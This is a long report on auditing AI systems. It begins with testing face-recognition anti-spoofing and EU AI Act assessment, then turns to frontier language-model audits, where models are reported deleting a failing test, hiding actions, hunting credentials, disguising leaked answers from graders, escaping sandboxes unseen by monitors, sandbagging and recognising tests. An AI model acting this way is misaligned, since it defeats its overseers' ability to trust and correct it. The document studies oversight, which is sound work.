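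A laboratory can test the attack detector alone or the whole system. The testing company iBeta (2022) describes certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, as a test of the whole system. Suppose a detector accepts 20% of masks as live faces, and the matcher then recognises 30% of those as the person the mask imitates. The failure rate would be 20% for the detector alone and 6% for the whole system. A company that plans to combine the detector with a different matcher needs the detector's own failure rate.

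The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the attack test, which focuses on attacks that need little expertise:

1. Fifteen people enrol in the system.
2. The laboratory chooses 14 types of fake, six simpler and eight harder, and tailors four of the harder ones to the product's technology.
3. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all, and checks that each is good enough to be a fair test.
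4. It presents every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts for each type and 2,100 in total.
5. It counts how many attempts the system accepts.

For phones and similar devices, the system may accept no more than 15% of attempts with any one type of fake at the lower levels of certification, and 7% at the higher levels. For remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with the photograph in an identity document, the limit is 7% for each type and 4% overall. The limit for each type is more important, because a system can meet the overall limit and still be easy to fool with one type. If it stopped 13 types completely but accepted half the attempts with a fourteenth, its overall rate would be only 3.6%, but an attacker who knew about the fourteenth type would get in half the time.

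The laboratory needs a working copy of the product for this, but not its source code. When the product consists only of software, the laboratory has sole control of it during the test and may not share the test images with the vendor. To measure false acceptances, the laboratory compares stored samples using a separate program supplied by the vendor, after checking that this program makes exactly the same decisions as the live product. NIST does not check whether the library it tests makes the same decisions as the product a company sells.

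In other respects, the vendor gets more help than NIST gives developers. The laboratory must tell the vendor well in advance which materials and procedures it will use to make the fakes, so the vendor can train its detector on them. The result may overstate how well the product resists fakes the vendor has not seen.

Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a recorded or computer-generated video straight into the software. The FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to document its protections against these injection attacks and the laboratory to check the document. A remote identity check can therefore pass without anyone attempting such an attack, though the Alliance says future versions of the requirements may include one.

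The programme also has an optional check for differences in performance between demographic groups. The test uses at least 245 people, and the system must wrongly reject fewer than 6% of attempts in every group by age, gender and skin tone. The check does not cover false acceptances, which NIST found varied between groups far more than false rejections did. A buyer who wants more detail than the certificate gives has to ask the vendor, because the laboratory may send its report only to the vendor and the FIDO Alliance.

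### How much a test without failures can prove

Suppose a system accepts a share p of the fakes it sees. The chance that it rejects all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

If a system rejects all 300 fakes in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it accepts fakes is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a test of that size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The test cannot establish a much lower rate, because a system that accepts one fake in 1,000 would still have a 74% chance of rejecting all 300.

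| Independent attempts, all rejected | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 10% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.54% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.08% |

The attempts in a real test are not independent, because a laboratory's 150 attempts with one type of fake use only 15 objects. If each object fools the system either nearly every time or almost never, ten attempts with it provide little more information than one, and the bound is closer to 18% than to 2%.

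The figure for 2,100 attempts is even easier to misuse. It is an average over 14 types of fake, but an attacker would choose whichever type works best. It also applies only to those types. If a system accepted every fake of a fifteenth type, no number of attempts with the other 14 would show it.

A system can also pass the 7% limit after accepting 10 of the 150 attempts with one type, or 6.7%. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits, since a product that only just meets them could fail by chance.

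The same mathematics applies to false acceptances of ordinary strangers. At the lower levels of certification, the laboratory tests 25 people, who form 300 pairs. The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence, so a test without errors gives an upper bound of 0.54% on the false acceptance rate, well within its limit of 1%. At 95% confidence, the bound would be almost exactly 1%.

The vendor must also attest, from its own tests, that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The laboratory checks whether its own results are consistent with this, but 300 pairs are too few to confirm it. A system with a true rate of one in 500, twenty times the attested limit, would have about a 55% chance of producing no errors in 300 independent comparisons.

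### Using design documents to choose the tests

Evaluators who know how a product works are more likely to think of a new type of fake. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, gives them an opportunity to learn how the product works. The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the threats to the product and the functions meant to counter them. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

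Evaluators see more of a product when the vendor seeks a higher level of assurance. At the lowest of the seven standard levels, they work mainly from the manuals and a description of the product's interfaces. From the second level they also receive design documents, and from the fourth, source code for the security functions. They use this material to list possible weaknesses and then try to exploit them. When judging a weakness, they consider the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product an attacker would need.

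ISO/IEC 19989 adapts this method to biometrics. iTeh's catalogue entry for the first part, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, lists laboratories that carry out Common Criteria evaluations among the intended users. The second part covers recognition errors, and the third covers presentation attacks.

Suppose a design document shows that a product switches to an infrared camera in the dark. Evaluators would know to repeat the attack tests with the lights off, whereas a laboratory without the document might test only the ordinary camera. The document gives evaluators a reason to test the infrared camera, but only the test can show whether that camera is weak.

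Source code is less useful when the attack detector is a neural network, because training determines which fakes it accepts. An evaluator would probably learn more from the training images. If the developer trained the detector only on printed photographs, the obvious tests would use other kinds of fake.

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the functions in the product's security target. The Biometrics iTC, a technical group that writes requirements for biometric products, makes presentation attack detection "selection-based" in a draft, meaning it is mandatory only if the vendor makes certain choices in the security target. A buyer therefore has to read the security target to find out whether the laboratory tested the product with fake biometrics.

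### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most products these laboratories test will not need a conformity assessment as biometric systems under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems, in Annex III, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they say they are, such as those that unlock a phone. The list includes systems that infer sensitive traits or emotions, and remote identification, such as checking faces in a street against a watchlist or searching a police database for a face from recorded video.

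Article 43 provides for two kinds of assessment. Under internal control, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) checks its own compliance. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The choice depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

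| System | Assessment |
|---|---|
| High-risk biometric system; provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| High-risk biometric system; no such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body |
| The same, for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place |
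| Other uses in Annex III, such as software for sorting job applications | Internal control |

A supplier of police systems that fully applies harmonised standards can choose internal control, in which case no outside body assesses the system before use. Otherwise, the supervisory authority would assess the system before a police force could use it. That authority will usually be the data protection regulator or a body with similar independence. In Britain, by contrast, the data protection regulator learned of the bias in the Police National Database's algorithm more than a year after ministers did.

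### The technical file and the order of access

Whichever procedure applies, the provider must compile a technical file. Annex IV lists its contents, which include much of the evidence that was missing from earlier cases:

| Required in the file | Who had to do without it |
|---|---|
| The system's version and how it relates to earlier ones | Arteaga, whose lawyer asked for it |
| Where the training data came from, its main characteristics, and how the provider selected and labelled it | South Wales Police |
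| Test methods and data, measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and signed and dated reports | Rite Aid |
| Expected accuracy, overall and for the specific groups on whom the system will be used | Essex Police, which had a supplier's figure based on four groups |
| The system's general logic, the main design choices and what it is designed to optimise | NIST, which could not explain why some algorithms had smaller differentials |

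The file does not have to contain source code or the network's parameters. It consists of the provider's own statements, so its value depends on whether somebody checks them. Under internal control, the provider checks them itself.

A notified body can go further. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, the official text of the procedure, sets the order in which it may do so:

1. It examines the technical file. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, including remotely.
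2. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It can demand the trained model and its parameters if it needs them to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means, has found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request.

A notified body can therefore obtain, at the start, the information about training data that NEC refused to give South Wales Police during a lawsuit. If the provider has recorded the sex and ethnicity of the people in the training images, the notified body could count the people in each group and compare the totals with the file.

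A notified body must also refuse the certificate, and explain why, if the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, which include being sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The provider then has to retrain the system before applying again. In the earlier cases, nobody had the power to reject a face recognition system because of its training data alone. A notified body that relies on the data alone could reject a system whose error rates are equal across groups, or accept one with unequal error rates because its training set looks balanced. Comparing the data with outcome tests would help it avoid both mistakes.

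Article 4a of the Act, added in July 2026, may make it harder for a notified body to check a provider's bias analysis. The article lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Providers must not give other parties access to those data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not state whether a notified body counts as another party. If the provider has deleted the ethnicity records, the notified body cannot repeat the analysis and would have to test the system on people it recruits itself.

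After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

### Explanations for users and for the people affected

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", any capability to provide information that helps explain an output. A provider whose product has no such capability can argue that this clause doesn't apply.

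A table of error rates at each threshold could give a police force much of what it needs under Article 13, and would help an operator interpret a score of 0.62 better than a heat map would. If the product does produce heat maps, Article 13 does not specifically require the provider to show that they are faithful to the network. A notified body could still ask for such evidence under Annex VII. Germany's BSI doubts that these explanations are reliable enough for assessments, so it would have good reason to ask for a test with known answers, such as one with repainted faces.

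Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

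Suppose police arrest a woman after a face search. Under Article 86, they might tell her that the software returned her photograph as a candidate, that an officer compared the two pictures, and that a witness then identified her. This would describe how people used the software but not why the network gave her photograph a high score. She could challenge the account, for example by pointing out that the witness was elsewhere. Other laws can restrict the right to an explanation, which may matter most in police investigations. The article also does not mention error rates or the other candidates, which would help her more than a general account of the search. Tybear Miles, by contrast, can obtain his candidate lists and key performance measures under the New Jersey ruling.

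### The position in late 2026

The requirements for high-risk biometric systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Article 13 but not the right in Article 86, which took effect in August 2026. However, that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies biometric systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A person who invokes Article 86 before then will probably face the objection that the system is not yet classified as high-risk.

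A provider that sold the first unit of a system before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until then, a supplier could have a reason to leave a biased algorithm unchanged, because retraining it might count as a significant change and require a full assessment.

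Harmonised standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. That standard does not allow biometric providers to choose internal control, because under Article 43 the choice depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and quality management is a separate duty. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted specifications in their place, every new high-risk biometric system will need assessment by a notified body or the authority that replaces it.

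It is unclear whether any member state has designated a notified body for biometrics. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. The codes that specify which biometric systems a body may assess became law only in July 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may assess AI in those products while they apply for designation, but this arrangement does not cover face recognition.

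Private certifiers already offer alternatives. In *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, Singal (2026) reported in October that the British Standards Institution (not the German agency with the same initials) had introduced a scheme for high-risk biometrics. Such a scheme may help a supplier prepare, but it cannot replace the assessment the Act requires. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Notification* page that only notified bodies may perform that assessment.

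No notified body is known to have used its power to examine a trained model. No provider has needed a certificate yet, so how notified bodies interpret "all other reasonable means" may not be known until 2028 or later.

### Should access to the model come last?

The first argument for allowing access to a model's parameters only as a last resort is that it protects trade secrets. A face recognition company's main product is its trained network, and anyone who copies the parameters can run it. A leaked copy would also help attackers, who could use it to search privately for images that fool the system. NIST's experience suggests that companies cooperate more readily when they can keep their methods secret.

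Cost is another reason. Every network needs a separate analysis, and the provider would probably pay for it through the notified body's fees. A small company might not be able to afford it. The analysis might also add little, since none of the decisions in the earlier cases depended on a network's parameters.

Existing practice weakens the argument that a model's parameters are too secret to share with assessors. Common Criteria laboratories already handle confidential source code, and NIST holds compiled software from competing developers. Annex VII gives notified bodies early access to training data, which may be as valuable to a competitor as the parameters, and lets them inspect it remotely. A provider could similarly let a notified body analyse the model on the provider's own computers.

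Common Criteria evaluators study a product's internals before testing so that they can choose better tests. Annex VII also prevents notified bodies from working this way, because it lets them examine the model only after they have exhausted other methods. The design information in the technical file partly makes up for this, but it cannot show what a network learned by accident.

Somebody could tamper with the training images so that the network matches anyone wearing a certain pattern to one particular person. The system could still pass every ordinary test, leaving the notified body no grounds for saying that its tests were insufficient. An analyst could not find the pattern by reading the parameters, but could use them to calculate how each pixel affects the score and search for images that produce false matches. This is much faster than trying patterns at random. Access to the model is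 therefore most useful for finding failures that the notified body can then reproduce.

Notified bodies also have a commercial reason not to request models. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, except when a public authority assesses the system. A notified body that often demands models could lose customers to less demanding competitors, and having to justify each request gives it an easy excuse to avoid a dispute with the provider.

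The law could keep the safeguards for trade secrets without requiring notified bodies to exhaust every alternative. A notified body could instead be required only to name the failure it wants to look for and explain why access to the model would help. Even under the present text, it could use its power to require further tests by asking the provider to search for images that cause false matches and hand over any it finds. The notified body could then check those images on a working copy of the system. But if the provider reported finding none, the notified body could not tell whether the provider had searched properly.

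## Internal evidence in audits of frontier models since 2025

A notified body may never need to examine the internals of a face matcher, because outcome tests usually show how often it fails. Outcome tests of frontier models are less conclusive, which is the main reason auditors have examined these models' internals more often since 2025. Most frontier models are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Developers connect them to tools such as web browsers and command lines so that they can work as agents on long tasks.

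### Why outcome tests settle less

A face matcher outputs a single number, which can be checked against whether two photographs show the same person. An agent repairing a program can take thousands of different actions, and evaluators may disagree about whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, describes a training task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its repair broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and truthfully reported that the five tests passed. An automatic score based on those five tests would count this as a success, but most people who read the log would call it cheating.

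The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that passes a difficult test may therefore lack the ability the test was meant to measure.

Rare failures also matter more when a model can act on its own. When Anthropic monitored transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, it found early versions of Mythos Preview clearly covering up what they had done in fewer than one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is that rare, an evaluator would need about three million independent tests with no failures (the 3/n rule from tests with fake faces). Each test might also have to last for hours, since Anthropic's automated audits could not easily imitate the long sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred.

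### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness may appear harmless in tests but behave differently in use.

AISI published evidence on 2 December 2026. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 96% measures how often the question came up, not how often it changed the model's behavior. It is also weak evidence that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that raised the question just as often in real conversations would have no such ability.

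Auditors have often relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this text is becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that they were being monitored.

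Checking actions alone has become less reliable too. AISI had models try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

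Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. Neither Mythos Preview nor another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation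 in its reasoning.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are unlabeled, like those in a face embedding.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. To build one for evaluation awareness, they collect prompts that describe a test and similar prompts that do not, and record the activations h for each. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

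P(test) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the test prompts and close to 0 for the others. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other and uses the difference as w. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, using prompts that included phrases such as "this is a test". A probe built this way may respond to the phrase and miss a test that nobody has announced. Anthropic found its own probe noisy.

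Researchers can build a probe only for a concept they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature. The name is a hypothesis, because a feature that is active on stories about burglary might represent burglary, crime in general or night-time.

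Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv

and compare its behaviour with and without the change. If v changes the behaviour more than random directions do, it has a causal effect. Steering resembles the test with repainted faces, in which researchers also made a change themselves and measured what followed.

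One of Anthropic's steering experiments shows that a feature's name is not enough to establish how it affects behavior. An early version of Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. A feature that the researchers had named "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model went about the task in ordinary ways. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active could not tell whether it was making the search more or less likely.

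Anthropic also trains a version of the model to describe activations in words, a method it calls an activation verbaliser. It warns that the descriptions may include invented details, but if a concept keeps appearing across tokens, it treats this as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept.

### Measuring awareness that a model does not express

Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for evaluation awareness that Mythos Preview did not mention in its text. It first removed audits that referred openly to testing or monitoring. The result depends heavily on the unit it counts:

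| What Anthropic counted | Share with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in audits | 7.6%, mostly unexpressed; another 9.4% were ambiguous |
| Separate conversations in audits | About 29%, unexpressed |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half, unexpressed |
| Single turns in real coding sessions | About 0.3% (7 of some 2,700) |

The 29% figure comes from Anthropic's summary. The coding sessions served as a control, and the low rate there suggests that the method seldom produces false positives on routine work. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives might be more common in tense real conversations that resemble the audits.

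Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It used steering to suppress three directions, related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, and repeated the audits on an early version of the model. Misbehaviour increased moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, but the rate stayed below that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, without steering. The ordinary audits therefore probably made this version look somewhat better than it was. The true effect could be larger, because Anthropic kept the steering weak enough to avoid garbled text, which may have left some of the awareness in place.

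Anthropic changed the measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit, and a second model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes 43% of audits as reaching 6, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap, because recognising a test invalidates the audit if the model behaves better as a result, but not if it behaves as usual. The experiment on Mythos Preview shows that Anthropic has a way to estimate this effect.

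### The hidden-objectives experiment

Nobody knows for certain what a real model's activations represent, so researchers have tested audit methods on models in which they planted problems. The best-known experiment is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025).

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, which the language model can learn to exploit. A red team, which plays the adversary, first trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned reward models score highly. Finally,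 the red team trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four blue teams, which knew nothing about the objective, had three days to investigate. Three had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data.

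This is good evidence that access can help, but the experiment does not show which kind of access mattered most, because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data. That team's failure could also have been bad luck. The training data gave unusually strong clues, since it included documents that described the reward models' mistakes in plain language. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, its training data would probably not contain such documents.

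### Detection rates and false alarms

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, into four copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, one copy was trained not to confess with a weaker method and the other with a stronger one. An automated investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

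| Tools added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied openings | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

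Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. The investigator sometimes ignored a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis.

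These results may underestimate what internal tools can do. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a skilled person might make better use of the same output. The researchers also applied the sparse autoencoder to only 50 general prompts, so a behaviour that appears only in a particular context might not have been active. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that well-designed outcome tests beat the internal tools they tried, and such tests do not require access to the model's parameters.

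The success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour to find. In face recognition terms, they resemble a TPIR without an FPIR. An investigator allowed ten guesses can make nine false accusations and still succeed. If ten of 1,000 models had a hidden behaviour, an auditor that detected 58% of those but also wrongly accused 10% of the rest would accuse about 6 models correctly and 99 wrongly. About 94% of its accusations would therefore be false.

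In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some of ten models to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A blue team could not reliably tell these models from the innocent ones. The sandbagging models defeated outcome tests by convincingly imitating a weaker model. Probes were more promising, but other behaviours that the red team had planted could make their results misleading. Further training on the test tasks restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms.

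The researchers could not calculate a detection rate from only ten models and one blue team. They also discount methods that worked only in later analysis, after they knew which models were sandbagging, because an auditor of a real model does not have that information.

Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in these games would help with behaviours that arise naturally. It instead measures how much a tool improves predictions of a model's behaviour, which can be checked without knowing what the activations mean.

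### Internal analysis in system cards

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic's cards include extensive analysis of the models' internals, and three examples show how much that analysis has affected decisions.

The clearest link between internal evidence and a decision is Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model widely. For the first time, the company kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of check. One was an audit that used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (consistent aims that conflict with the developer's intentions) and recommended going ahead. Staff gained access on 24 February 2026.

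The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in monitored use afterwards. Early versions searched for credentials, worked around restrictions and in a few cases hid what they had done. The internal analysis was one part of a mostly behavioural review, so it is impossible to tell whether it changed the decision. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without access to that early version and its activations. The better-known decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public was based instead on tests showing that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

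Anthropic also used internal analysis to claim that the model represented its own rule-breaking as rule-breaking. In one case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked figure with a confidence interval it had widened to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating and avoiding suspicion were active. But the model had written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the log could reach the same conclusion without the features.

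The internal evidence added more when the model used macros (small automated scripts) against instructions and set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to "True". The model's text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned deceiving one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

Such findings did influence training. Anthropic searched samples of training transcripts for unusually strong activity in features linked to deception and similar concepts, and sometimes fixed the problems it found. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. A million ordinary transcripts would produce about 10,000 flags for each feature, so the company grouped and filtered them before people read the worst. It does not report how many bad transcripts the search missed. Anthropic similarly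 claimed that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Outsiders can read the published excerpts but cannot choose other transcripts or check how the researchers named the features.

In the third case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the formal rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cites recent incidents, not interpretability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents in logs, which is also where the FTC found its evidence in the Rite Aid case.

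A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but omitted a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outsider with the logs could repeat that search without access to the model's parameters.

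METR (2026) had narrower access when it assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It used ordinary access to the model's outputs and some information from Anthropic. METR could not check the 43% figure for evaluation awareness with that access, because the figure depends on activations. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR had much more internal information for a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

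### Can these methods support assurance?

Google DeepMind's paper defines a safety case as an assessable argument that shows how a developer has reduced risks to an appropriate level. It discusses two such arguments, one that a model is unable to cause a given harm and another that safeguards would control the model even if it tried. Neither requires reading the model's goals from its activations.

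Anthropic relies more on what it can learn about the model's dispositions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from alignment assessments, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. In April, the company wrote that unexpressed evaluation awareness was rare enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of Mythos Preview's unusual behaviour. The best argument for this view is that the methods support one another. Steering can test a feature, logs can confirm what it suggests, and a model would have to evade all of these methods to hide a serious problem.

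*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is more sceptical, concluding that such games are useful for finding out how methods fail but cannot yet provide "quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. Anthropic concedes in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

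The sceptics have the stronger case on assurance, because the methods are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. When an active feature leads an investigator to a transcript in which a model deleted a test, anyone with the transcript can confirm the deletion, even if the feature was mislabelled. When no relevant feature is active, the model may be behaving well, or the autoencoder may have no feature for what the model is doing. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to know how often the method misses real problems, and nobody has measured that for a frontier model's natural behaviour.

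Training can also make interpretability methods less reliable. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping a deception feature inactive, the model might learn to deceive without activating it. Anthropic says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. But it does change its training to fix problems found using the features, which could have a similar but weaker effect. An auditor would want to know how often it has done this.

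Internal methods could still help settle a dispute that outcome tests cannot. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have recognised the test. An experimenter could use steering to suppress the newer models' evaluation awareness and run the same test again. If the attacks returned, and random steering of the same strength did not bring them back, recognition of the test would be the more likely explanation. To run that experiment, AISI would need access to the models' activations, or Anthropic would have to run it on AISI's behalf.

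## What an auditor of a frontier model can demand and how to check it

AISI could access those activations only with Anthropic's consent, because AISI has no regulation to enforce. The European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026. Most other outsiders depend on what developers have promised or agreed to.

### The European Commission's powers

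The AI Act regulates frontier models as general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The FTC could charge IntelliVision over its training data only because the company had advertised a false figure, whereas the Commission can request such a figure and fine the provider if it is false.

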